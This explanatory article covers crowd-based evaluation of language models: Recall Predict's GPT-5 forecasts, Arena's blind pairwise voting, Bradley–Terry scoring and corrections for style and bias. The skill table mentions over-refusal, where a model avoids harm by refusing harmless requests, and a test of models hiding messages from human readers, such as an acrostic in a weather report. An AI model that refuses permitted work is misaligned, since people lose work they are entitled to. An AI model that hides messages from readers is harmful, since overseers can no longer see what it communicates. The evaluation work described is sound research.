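# Crowd forecasts and head-to-head rankings of language models, and how the skills communities choose differ from lab benchmarks

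## What does it mean for a crowd to predict, compare and rank language models?

People who build or buy language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have mostly compared them by test scores. Since 2023 they have also been able to ask the public. On some websites, visitors read two models' answers to the same question and pick the better one. On others, they propose skills to test or predict which model will do best. The largest site for comparing answers is Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. By Arena's own count, its users had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. The fullest record of public forecasting comes from Recall Predict, a game from August 2025. Recall, the blockchain project behind the game, reports that 158,175 people made 7.8 million forecasts about how GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, would do against 50 other models.

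### Benchmarks, evals and four ways to grade an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the set usually consists of sample prompts (the text a user gives a model) and their correct answers. For example, the OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking takes no judgment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its profile *GPT-5* that GPT-5 scored 91% on it and xAI's Grok 4 scored 84%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, GPT-5 scored 10% and Grok 4 scored 16%. Both benchmarks have objective answer keys, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders, so whoever picks the benchmark has some influence on the ranking.

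An eval is a single graded test, usually one prompt with criteria for judging the answer. Platforms group evals by skill, a named ability or behaviour such as summarising documents. "Skill" is a loose term. For example, one skill Recall tested was leaving out em dashes when the user asks for none, which is closer to a habit than an ability.

How to grade an eval depends on the task. Suppose a manager asks a model to write a short message that kindly tells an employee who has been counting on a promotion that somebody else got the job.

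Grading with an exact key means comparing the answer with a stored one, or having a program check some property of it. A program could check whether the manager's message stays under 120 words and includes the employee's name, but not whether it is kind.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached. The criteria for the manager's message could be that it gives the decision in the first two sentences and that it doesn't hint at a promotion next year that nobody has approved. A rubric gets closer to what the manager wants, but somebody has to read the message and apply the criteria.

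That reader can be an LLM judge, a language model used to grade other models' answers. It receives the request, one or more answers and usually some criteria, and it returns a score or a preference. LLM judges can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon at low cost, but they have biases, including favouring longer answers and favouring an answer because of its position in the order. EQ-Bench 3, a 2025 test of emotional intelligence, puts models through difficult role-plays and uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. It computes the overall score from comparisons between pairs of models, and its leaderboard has separate columns for traits such as warmth, empathy and moralising.

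The last way is to ask people. A voter reads two answers and judges which is better, with no answer key and normally no rubric, and doesn't have to explain the choice. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes the process, which Arena calls a battle. The user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. A battle is a kind of head-to-head contest, which compares two models on the same task and ends in a win, a loss or a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its contests that it wins. Users can also declare a tie or reject both answers, and LMArena counts only votes on anonymous models towards its rankings. A statistical model then turns the votes into one score per language model.

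### Three jobs, and who is good at them

A crowd can choose the tasks for language models, forecast which models will do best, or judge what they produce. Recall's launch announcement on Product Hunt, a website where startups present new products, listed these as separate ways to take part. Users could predict performance and submit skills or prompts immediately, while judging traits such as helpfulness and trustworthiness was marked "soon".

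The manager's message shows how little the three jobs have in common.

Before language models can be tested on breaking bad news, somebody has to think the skill belongs in a test. In *Show HN*, Recall's co-founder Andrew Hill, posting as andrewxhill (2025), listed "empathy under bad news" among the skills already on the site, along with difficult mathematics and code generation. The people best placed to propose this skill and write evals for it are those who have had to deliver bad news or have received it badly delivered. They don't need to know one model from another, because what matters is that they know the usual failures, such as a refusal that appears only in the third paragraph, or praise so warm that the reader takes it for a yes. A single person with a good idea can be enough. Hill's example is the programmer Simon Willison, who asks models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a prompt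 that Hill thinks revealed things no benchmark had caught.

A forecast is a person's prediction of which model will win, made before the result is known. The forecaster has no message to read, because no model has written it yet. It helps to know how a company's earlier models wrote, what has changed since, and how the grading works, which is easy to overlook. If an LLM judge marks the messages, the forecaster has to predict how that judge will score them, and what the disappointed employee would have thought of the message no longer matters.

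A forecaster can also name the newest model every time, without any view about kindness. The accuracy of that policy is a base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurs overall. The policy can fail. On DistressBench, a Scale Labs benchmark for the quality of a model's crisis support, muse-spark-1.2 ranks first with 88.39 points and the higher-numbered muse-spark-1.3 ranks second with 84.88. The gap is well outside the stated margins of 0.93 on each score.

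Judging starts once both messages are on the screen. The voter needs to be able to imagine opening such a message at work. Knowing about the models doesn't help, and Arena hides their names so that this knowledge can't affect the vote. Other tasks require more of a voter. Someone comparing two mathematical proofs, for example, has to be able to follow them. In the post, Hill cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's observation that random crowds often miss the better answer, and bets that some people have a sharper intuition than others about how models behave. Karpathy's observation concerns judging, while Hill's bet is mainly about forecasting, and a person could easily be good at one and poor at the other. A hospital chaplain might write an excellent eval for bad news and vote sensibly on the answers without knowing which of fifty models will win, while someone who follows every model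 release might predict the winner but write a poor eval and judge the answers badly.

On Recall Predict, far more people made predictions than contributed skills and evals. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future* thanks 158,175 predictors and nearly 5,000 contributors, or roughly one contributor for every thirty predictors. On Arena, the same person supplies the test by typing a prompt and then votes on the answers, all within a minute or two.

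The terms these sites use can make forecasts look like results. Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025) gives GPT-5 an "overall win rate" of 73.1%, from 4,134,241 "wins" in 5,653,090 comparisons. The figures date from 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, so Recall had not yet held any of these contests. Each "win" is one forecast in GPT-5's favour. Likewise, the 31.5% beside Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the empathy column is the share of forecasts that picked Gemini over GPT-5.

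### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Chatbot Arena opened on 24 April 2023 as a research prototype at the University of California, Berkeley, with a team that LMArena later described as "just a handful of PhD students and undergrads". In March 2024 the team began testing models for their developers, including unreleased ones that appeared on the site under code names. Arena still does this and shares some user feedback with the developers, according to its *How It Works*. By late April 2025 the site had gathered more than 3 million votes and covered over 400 public models, along with some 300 tests of models before release. Arena put the number of pairings shown to users in the tens of millions, so people who saw two answers usually did not vote.

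That same month the project became a company, and in May it raised $100 million.

Product Hunt's *Recall Predict* (2025) dates the launch of the Recall Predict game to 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out. By 6 August the game had 105,551 users and about 5.7 million of its final 7.8 million forecasts. Recall offered rewards for taking part, whereas Arena's voters are unpaid. Once GPT-5 was available, Recall tested it and its rivals on eight skills in what it calls the Model Arena. One of the eight was "Empathy (Bad News)", renamed "Compassionate Communication". On 3 September 2025, Recall published its comparison of the forecasts with the test results.

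Two weeks later LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses and to the AI labs whose models it ranks. It took the name Arena on 28 January 2026, a few weeks after a funding round that valued it at $1.7 billion. By the end of June the paid service had annualized revenue of $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*), and the site had more than 10 million monthly users. Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). With that announcement it released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI can depart from human values in real use. By then the company had expanded beyond votes to measure factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks on their own.

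### Who does which job on each platform

Other organisations divide the work differently. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, runs SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by users' preferences in everyday chat. Prolific, which recruits participants for research, runs HUMAINE. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* lists the demographic groups with which each model does best and worst, and an LLM judge sorts the conversations by topic and type of task.

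Some crowds only forecast how models will rank. In June 2025, the pharmaceutical company Roche asked the public a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). It asked who would lead Arena's text ranking at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 30 September. When the question was drafted in late May, Google was in first place with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1446 points. Betting markets let people stake money on much the same question. These forecasters don't write prompts or read the models' answers, and the result depends on the votes of Arena's users.

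| Platform | Who chooses the task | Who forecasts | Who judges | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall Predict with its Model Arena | The public proposes skills and evals, and Recall decides which to accept | The public | Recall's Model Arena, by the grading set for each eval | Forecasts by model and skill; a leaderboard for each skill |
| Arena | Each user, by typing a prompt | Nobody | The same user, by vote | Leaderboards; some datasets of prompts and votes |
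| SEAL Showdown (Scale AI) | Each user, in everyday chat | Nobody | The same user, by preference | A leaderboard |
| HUMAINE (Prolific) | Participants, in conversation with the models | Nobody | The participants; an LLM judge analyses the conversations | Results by demographic group; the chance of one model beating another |
| Betting markets on AI rankings | The market's operator, by picking an existing ranking | Traders, with money at stake | Whoever judges for that ranking, such as Arena's voters | Prices, which serve as odds |
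| Typical lab benchmark | The researchers who write it, and the lab that decides to report it | Nobody | An answer key, a program or an LLM judge | Scores, usually percentages; sometimes the questions |

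## How did Recall Predict turn public proposals into a test of GPT-5?

Recall's team built Predict because they distrusted benchmark scores, and they called it an "ungameable" alternative. Hill, writing as andrewxhill, complained in the launch post that benchmarks quickly leak into training data while labs keep declaring progress. His colleague Michael, who posted on Product Hunt as msena, gave the example of Grok 4, which he thought had done far better on benchmarks than with real users.

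The pelican test that Hill admired is informal. Willison asks a model to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code, and judges the result by eye. One attempt that Willison (2025) posted in November showed a dark grey bird with a yellow crest, leaning forward in a racing pose. Anyone can see whether the bird is on the bicycle without an answer key. But the prompt is now famous, so a lab could train a model to do well on it. Predict planned to collect equally odd prompts and keep them hidden until GPT-5 came out.

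The team also wanted to act on Hill's bet about intuition by finding the people who had it and giving their judgment more weight in later rounds. One round can't do much to identify them, because GPT-5 won most of its contests and anyone who backed it every time would have looked perceptive, whether or not they had that intuition.

### From proposal to leaderboard

Empathy is the easiest skill to trace because it appears at every stage, from Hill's launch post to the September leaderboards. Neither launch post identifies who proposed it, and the team may have added it to get the game started.

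Anyone could suggest a skill. Recall promised in its documentation to add suggestions that gained "community support", but didn't define support or explain how people should express it. A commenter under Hill's post asked how the system would decide which skills and evals to include. Hill had written of "accepted" evals, which implies that some were rejected. The list of skills was also changing. Two of the four examples in his post, difficult mathematics and resistance to memory manipulation, were missing from the nine skills open to forecasts on 6 August.

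Once a skill was on the site, people could write evals for it. An eval for empathy might ask a model to tell a patient that a scan has found a tumour, and include criteria for a good answer. Hill wanted the crowd to define the scoring as well as the tasks. On Product Hunt, the team asked for weird failure modes and half-baked ideas that no model could have memorised.

Recall kept the accepted evals private, so forecasters had only the name of each skill and any description that came with it. On the site, they saw GPT-5 beside another model and predicted whether GPT-5 would be stronger or weaker. Fifty opponents and nine skills made 450 possible pairings, and the average participant made about 49 forecasts.

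Every pair included GPT-5, so nobody forecast how two other models, such as Claude and Gemini, would compare. Recall's list of opponents included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but also Mistral Tiny, Llemma 7b (a small mathematics model), and a model specialised in Solidity, a programming language for blockchain contracts. In a plain count of wins, beating the Solidity model on empathy counts as much as beating Gemini.

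After GPT-5 was released, the Model Arena tests took no more than three weeks. Recall published a report on them, *Recall Model Arena: Experiments with Community-Driven Evals*, on 28 August. The comparison with the forecasts followed six days later.

In that comparison and on the accompanying results page, Recall did not say how many evals it used for each skill or who the graders were. It thanked nearly 5,000 people for contributing skills or evals, but that figure doesn't show how many of their evals it used. The number matters because one doubtful pass-or-fail mark moves a skill's score by ten percentage points if the skill has ten evals, but by half a point if it has 200.

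It is just as unclear who or what graded a skill like compassion, since human judging wasn't yet available at launch. Recall's *Skill markets*, a later page of documentation, describes automatic scoring for objective skills and "human or AI judging" for subjective ones. That page covers markets Recall built later, and the Model Arena may or may not have graded empathy the same way in August.

Even the win rates are hard to reconstruct. Recall reported that GPT-5 was more deceptive than its opponents 24.4% of the time. With one result against each of fifty opponents, the rate would be a multiple of 2%, so Recall must have counted another way. It may have compared the models eval by eval, left some opponents out, or given more weight to pairings that drew more forecasts.

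The overall win rate of 65.8% has a similar problem. Recall's results page listed a narrow 95% confidence interval of 65.5% to 66.1%. But fifty opponents on eight skills make only 400 pairings, and if each counted once, the interval would extend more than four points on either side.

### The promised record

Hill planned to publish every prompt, response and grade after GPT-5's release, with a checksum recorded on a blockchain. A checksum is a short string that a program computes from a file, and the string will be different if anyone changes even a comma in the file. A blockchain is a public ledger copied across many computers, which makes old entries very hard to alter.

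A checksum can show only whether files have changed since it was recorded. If Recall recorded one for the empathy prompts on 6 August, anyone could run the published prompts through the same program and use a match to confirm that Recall hadn't swapped in different prompts after seeing GPT-5's answers. A checksum from September couldn't rule that out. Hill's post doesn't specify when Recall recorded the checksum. Eren (2025), in *Recall*, an analysis for the crypto research firm Four Pillars, described it as proof that nobody had altered the data before or after the release, which would require the earlier date. A checksum from either date couldn't show that the prompts were good or that the grading was fair.

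Recall carried out at least part of the plan. Recall's *Model Arena* (2025), the post that compared forecasts with results, links to a dataset of the forecasts and to the leaderboards. It describes these as the full results, but neither the post nor the results page mentions prompts, answers, individual grades or a checksum. If Recall did publish the rest, it was most likely in the report of 28 August. Without the prompts and grades, readers can see how a model ranked on empathy but can't check the answers behind that ranking.

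Keeping the evals private probably made little difference to GPT-5. The game opened five days before the release, so OpenAI could hardly have trained the model on the public's proposals even if Recall had published them all. Privacy would matter more for the next model, but there Hill's two promises conflict, because any lab can train on a prompt once Recall publishes it. A set of evals is therefore useful for roughly one release.

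### What a higher score means

The higher score wins on Recall's leaderboards, but a higher score isn't always better. Recall's results post explains what a higher score means for four of the skills. For the other four, Recall gave only one-line descriptions in *Skill markets*, so the table uses the most natural reading of each. Recall also renamed several skills between the forecasts and the results.

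| Name during forecasting | Name on the leaderboard | What Recall described testing | What a win means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Messages | Deceptive Communication | Hiding messages from human readers when told to | More deception |
| Ethical Navigation | Ethical Conformity | Keeping to ethical limits when a user asks the model to bend them | Firmer limits |
| Harm Avoidance | Harm Avoidance | Refusing to give guidance on harmful, illegal or unethical activities | Better at refusing |
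| No Em Dashes | Respect No Em Dashes | Leaving out em dashes when told to | More obedience |
| Empathy (Bad News) | Compassionate Communication | Speaking honestly and compassionately about sensitive matters such as health | Presumably more compassion |
| Persuasiveness | Persuasiveness | Writing persuasive messages | Presumably more persuasive writing |
| Code Generation | JavaScript Coding | Writing accurate, working code | Presumably better code |
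| Document Summaries | Document Summarization | Turning long documents into short, readable summaries | Presumably better summaries |
| Image Generation | None | Nothing | No result |

The deception score needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose a user tells a model to hide "the meeting is off" in the first letters of a weather report. The model should score low if it refuses, but also if it tries and fails. Recall used "ability" and "willingness" interchangeably here, and took GPT-5's low win rate as a sign that it was less willing to deceive than many older models. That may be right, but a lack of skill would also produce a low win rate. *Skill markets* gives a different description, which covers detecting secret messages as well as hiding them.

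The change of name also affects what the forecasts mean. Recall asked people whether GPT-5 would be stronger or weaker at "Hidden Messages", and someone who picked GPT-5 could easily have meant that it would be good at a kind of word puzzle. Recall later said these people expected GPT-5 to be "more deceptive", and wondered whether fear of advanced AI had shaped their forecasts. It seems at least as likely that they expected the newest model to be better at most things.

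Recall described its ethics test in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the results post, a high score means that the model keeps to its own ethical limits when a user pushes against them. In *Skill markets*, the task is to answer accurately while leaving out censored information. If a company told its chatbot to describe a faulty heater without mentioning the people it burned, a model with firm limits might refuse, but under the second description a model would do well by omitting the injuries and getting everything else right. The word "conformity" fits the second description better, but Recall interpreted the results using the first.

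Harm avoidance is simpler, but a model could avoid harm by refusing every request. A good test therefore includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and penalizes models that refuse them. Neither of Recall's descriptions mentions such a penalty. The em dash score is the clearest of the eight because a program can count dashes. Recall treated it as a signal of general compliance, but a model's use of one punctuation mark is weak evidence of that.

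The leaderboard tested code generation only in JavaScript, a narrower skill than the one people had made forecasts about. If someone had predicted a win for GPT-5 because of its reputation in Python, the result they got was for a different language.

People were still making forecasts about image generation on 6 August, but it had no leaderboard in September, and Recall didn't explain why in the results post. The likely reason is that most of the fifty opponents produce only text. Recall could have asked for drawings in SVG, as Willison does, because a text model can write the code. The total of 7.8 million forecasts either leaves out those about images or includes a large number that nobody could check.

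### Skill markets, later arenas and closure

Three weeks after publishing the comparison, Recall announced skill markets, a new way of choosing skills that ran on a crypto token, RECALL. Union Square Ventures' *Recall* (2025), a post by one of the company's investors, dates the launch of both the markets and the token to 15 October 2025.

In the full design, anyone could open a market for a skill by setting the test, the judging criteria and a minimum stake. People who wanted AI with that skill would deposit tokens to fund competitions. Developers would enter their models, and other users would put tokens on the entries they thought would do well. After each round, a program on the blockchain would pay the winners and the people who backed them. Recall's example is a market for writing tools that keep an author's voice, with 10,000 human judges and a threshold of 100 tokens.

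This replaced Predict's vague "community support" with something countable, but it also gave more say to people with more tokens. Eren described an earlier version in which a skill that attracted 30% of the deposits would receive 30% of the rewards. Someone with years of experience breaking bad news to families would have had no influence on that split if they owned no tokens. People with money staked on a model would also have had a reason to care how the judges ruled. Recall responded by making the judges stake tokens too, as a guarantee of honesty.

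Recall chose the starter markets itself and left markets for any skill users wanted to fund to the next stage of its plan. *Skill markets* lists ten starter markets: the eight skills from the GPT-5 test and two kinds of cryptocurrency trading. Users staked tokens in return for credits, spent the credits on models they believed in, and earned more tokens if those models did well. Recall also planned larger rewards for people with a record of picking well, in line with the earlier hope of finding people with good intuition.

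Later arenas moved further from the original game. In Recall's *NFL Arena*, the language models themselves forecast American football games. Recall argued that many published accuracy figures for such forecasts come from past seasons, whose results a model may already have seen. The results of games that haven't been played can't leak, so forecasting them addresses the problem Hill started from more thoroughly than private prompts do, although it only works for skills that involve prediction. In *AI Arenas for Everything*, Recall offered to set up a contest for any skill a customer chose, with human evaluators if needed. It still invited suggestions from the public in the comments on *What is In the Arena?*, a page for its newsletter.

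The Recall Foundation, the Cayman Islands non-profit that oversaw the project, announced on 30 October 2026 that it would stop development, having decided that the project was no longer commercially viable, according to CoinMarketCap's *What is Recall (RECALL)?* (2026). Whale Alert's *Recall Foundation to shut down, burn 35.86% of RECALL supply* (2026) reports that the remaining money would go to creditors and closing costs, and that token holders would receive nothing. The foundation scheduled the app to become read-only on 30 November, which rules out new competitions.

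## How do pairwise votes become a ranking?

A plain win rate treats weak and strong opponents alike, so a model that wins 90% of its contests against Mistral Tiny can score higher than a better model that wins half of its contests against Gemini. Arena has ranked hundreds of models, and they have not all faced the same opponents equally often, so it estimates all their strengths together from the record of which models met and which won.

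### From a prompt to a vote

Suppose someone pastes a stiff paragraph from a job application into Arena and asks for a warmer version. Answers from two unnamed models appear side by side. The user can vote immediately or ask for changes first. According to Arena's help pages, the same two models keep answering until the user votes.

The models' names then appear. If the user continues the chat, Arena draws two new models for the next answer. After a tie or a rejection of both answers, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side of the screen as context, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Every vote in a session counts separately towards the scores. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, but one session in LMArena's data ran to 118 votes.

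Users can also pick two models by name in a mode called Side by Side, but Arena's *FAQ* excludes those votes from the rankings.

Arena chooses which models compete in each battle. The rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* require every battle to include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. The other battles can include unreleased models under code names. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, though Arena reserves the right to change the odds.

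### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena turns the votes into scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. This model gives each competitor a single positive number called its strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so if A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, A should win 60% of the time.

Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like that of chess ratings. If R is a model's Arena score, then

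P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means the model with the higher score is predicted to win a vote at odds of 10 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Arena could add 500 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. A score of 1500 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in each case. On Arena's scale, odds of 1.5 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, so A is 70 points above B and B is 70 points above C. The 140-point gap between A and C implies odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This estimate doesn't require any battles between A and C, so Arena can rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair.

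Real data never fit together so neatly, so Arena looks for the scores that best fit all the results. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values. Each battle becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for every other model, along with the result. A program then searches for the scores that make the recorded results most probable. In the basic version, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals the number it won.

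The formula doesn't account for ties. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, but this loses information. Two models that tie 100 times get the same scores as two that win 50 battles each, even though voters may have seen no difference in the first case and had strong, opposing opinions in the second. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds an explicit model of ties, which fits Arena's votes significantly better.

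### Why the scores are not Elo ratings

Many people call Arena scores Elo ratings, after the system that chess federations use. LMArena long encouraged this, and in January 2026 it still told users in its FAQ that each vote updated the scores through the Elo system. That description was well out of date by then, since *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research paper on the site's design, already used the Bradley–Terry model, and Li and colleagues refer to the scores as "formerly" Elo. LMArena now names Bradley–Terry in its FAQ.

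The two systems share the formula for the chance of winning, but they arrive at the ratings differently. An Elo rating changes after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose players A and B both start at 1500, with K at 20. If A wins the first game, A rises to 1510 and B drops to 1490. The formula now gives A a 53% chance of winning the second game, so if B wins it, A loses slightly more points than it gained. Each player has won once, but B finishes ahead, with 1500.6 to A's 1499.4, because its win came last.

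Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess, where players improve and decline over the years. A fixed version of a language model doesn't get better with practice. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the battles at once, so two models that only faced each other and won equally often would tie, whichever won first.

The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers compared four ranking methods from AI leaderboards, sports and games, and found that they could produce different results from the same set of votes.

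### What a gap in points is worth

Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard correspond to win rates very close to 50%, though they attract a lot of attention. The examples in the table come from the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model | Example from November 2026 |
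|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | 7th place against 10th |
| 7 | 51.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) against Gemini 4 Argon (1520) |
| 30 | 54.3% | Gemini 4 Argon against Gemini 4 Hydrogen (1490), joint 18th |
| 100 | 64.0% | None in the top 29, which span 45 points |

Carbon was ranked first and Hydrogen eighteenth. Someone who compared their answers for a day, and chose a winner each time, should expect to choose Carbon about 55 times in 100, and might well not notice the difference in rank.

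When many models have similar scores, a model's rank can also change a lot while its score hardly changes. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.6 in second place with 1505 points. By mid-November it had lost two points and was in eighth place, mainly because newer models had entered above it.

### How many votes a score needs

A model exactly as good as its opponents should win about 500 of 1,000 battles, but chance will put the count anywhere from 469 to 531 about 95% of the time. With 531 wins, the model would appear 22 points stronger than it is, so 1,000 votes leave a margin of about ±22 points. With 27,000 votes, the margin falls to about ±4. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

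Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. A margin of ±22 points is wide compared with the gaps on the leaderboard, where 24 points separated first place from seventh in November.

The published margins are somewhat wider than this simple calculation gives. In the September ranking, Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 on 72,099 votes, where the calculation gives about ±2.5, and Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 on 27,189 votes. Uncertainty in the opponents' scores and Arena's weighting of battles both widen the margins. The published margins may still be too narrow if Arena calculates them as though every vote were independent, because 118 votes from one person in one sitting reflect only that person's taste.

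In July 2025, Arena changed how it computes the margins. Until then it used bootstrapping: it drew many random samples from the recorded battles, calculated the scores for each sample and measured how much they varied. It now uses a formula that gives nearly identical margins with much less computation, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Since November 2025, the leaderboard has shown two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score. The rank spread gives the best and worst rank that the margins allow. Arena bases this spread on the models' confidence intervals, the ranges set by those margins. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own.

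In September, Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and Opus 4.6's from 1501 to 1509. These intervals overlap, so Opus 4.6 could be first. Fable 5 could also be third or lower, because the intervals of Opus 4.6 and the third-placed Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 1504, both extend above 1502, the bottom of Fable 5's interval.

This rule requires a larger gap to declare one model better than another than a direct test of the difference would. With margins of ±5 and ±4, two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 9 points apart. A direct test would need a gap of only about 6.4 points, if the errors in the two scores were independent. Two models 8 points apart would therefore count as tied on Arena even though the votes gave fairly good evidence of a difference. A 2-point gap is much harder to detect, because the two models would have to meet about 116,000 times before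 the margin of error on their win rate became as small as the stronger model's expected lead over 50%.

### How style control works

Voters tend to like long answers with headings and bullet points. On 28 August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for this called style control.

The method adds terms to the regression. Without them, the expected gap in a battle is the left-hand model's score minus the right-hand model's score. With them, it becomes

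R_left − R_right + g₁ × length + g₂ × headings + g₃ × bold + g₄ × lists

Here "length" is the difference in length between the two answers, counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The other three terms measure differences in formatting. The program estimates the g values at the same time as the scores. The g values measure how much an advantage in length or formatting affects the votes.

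Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for both answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The length term is 20/1020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that g₁ is 40 points. If one model wrote 300 tokens and the other 100, the length term would be 200/400, or 0.5, and the longer answer would gain 20 points from its length. If the models were otherwise equal, the ordinary ranking would put the wordier one 20 points ahead, and style control would rank them equally.

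The program can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because each model's answers vary in length. The same two models meet many times, and sometimes the usually terse one writes more. If voters favour it more often then, length appears to help. But the program estimates a single g₁ for all models and prompts. If extra length improves an explanation of tax law but spoils a birthday message, the correction uses an average that is wrong for both.

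When Li and colleagues applied the method, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, fell below most of the frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The correction can also remove too much. A worked solution to a logic puzzle is longer than a bare answer and often better. Li and colleagues say this kind of reasoning could increase both length and quality, and they hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), LMArena extended the method to the number of emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. It acknowledged the same difficulty, since cheerful answers may also tend to be good.

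Style control began as an optional view and later became the default for ordinary chat. The changelog shows that this had happened by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception for the leaderboard of models that search the web. Style seemed to affect votes differently on that leaderboard, so Arena returned it to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores while studying the question. Other sites use similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one that also accounts for how long answers take to load.

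### Which votes count, and for how much

Some models appear in far more battles than others. New models start with none, and retired models stop collecting votes. Retired models' old battles stay in the calculation because they still provide information about their opponents. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind occur. If one pair of models has met 1,000 times and another pair 100 times, a battle between the first pair counts about a tenth as much as one between the second.

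Arena says this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the chances of appearing. Weighting is useful because the Bradley–Terry model is an approximation, so the best-fitting scores can depend on which pairs met most often. If the model were exactly right, the scores would be right on average without weights, because the formula already accounts for the strength of the opponents, and weighting would only widen the margins of error.

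Arena removes some votes before calculating the scores. In July 2025 it strengthened two of its filters. The first limits repeated prompts. If thousands of people typed "hello", the ranking would partly measure how well models respond to that greeting. Arena counts how often each prompt occurs and keeps only a limited number of examples for the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes.

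Arena's other filter discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. A user who asks "What is your name?" and gets a truthful reply is no longer voting blind. A language model identifies these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes.

Arena has since added more filters. In September 2025 it began to exclude users whose voting patterns were odd enough that they were probably voting at random. In October it removed the rare battles in which a model was compared with itself, which could happen when Arena was using two connections to the same model. In January 2026 it made its filters more consistent across all votes, and the rankings changed very little.

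Arena counts votes cast before a model's release, but marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

In December 2025 LMArena published Arena-Rank, the program that calculates its rankings. Outsiders can check the method by running the program on the votes the company has released, but they can't reproduce the full leaderboard because those votes are only a fraction of the total.

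### Votes from converted chats

A new source of votes can introduce new biases, as a change to Arena in 2026 shows. Besides battles, Arena lets users chat with a single model of their choice. In March it began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and on 12 May it started counting the resulting votes towards the leaderboards.

Arena gained many more votes this way, and they came from different kinds of conversation. These users were often in the middle of a task, and their prompts were longer, harder and more often about code than usual. Arena also left out every battle in which the user skipped the vote, so the new data contained no ties.

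Arena found two biases in the new votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, perhaps because people who had asked for one answer read the first one they saw. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

The preference for the left is the less serious of the two biases. If Arena assigns sides at random, every model is on the left about half the time, and the advantage mostly cancels out. Someone who has been chatting with Claude is also more likely to prefer a Claude model in the battle that follows. This bias doesn't cancel out, because a company whose models attract many direct chats would gain points from its existing popularity.

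Arena corrected both biases as it does for style, by adding a term for each to the regression. It can estimate the company effect because the same two models meet in some conversations that one of their companies started and in others that neither company started. Arena applied the correction to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

As with length, the term may remove some real quality along with the bias. A newer Claude model might be better than Gemini at continuing a conversation that an older Claude model began, for example by keeping the same layout and tone. The regression can't separate this advantage from mere familiarity, so it subtracts both.

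### The recount of Claude Fable 5

A Bradley–Terry score also assumes that each name on the leaderboard refers to the same model throughout. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores for code, vision, documents and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason, but the cutoff date suggests that the model behind the name may have changed around then.

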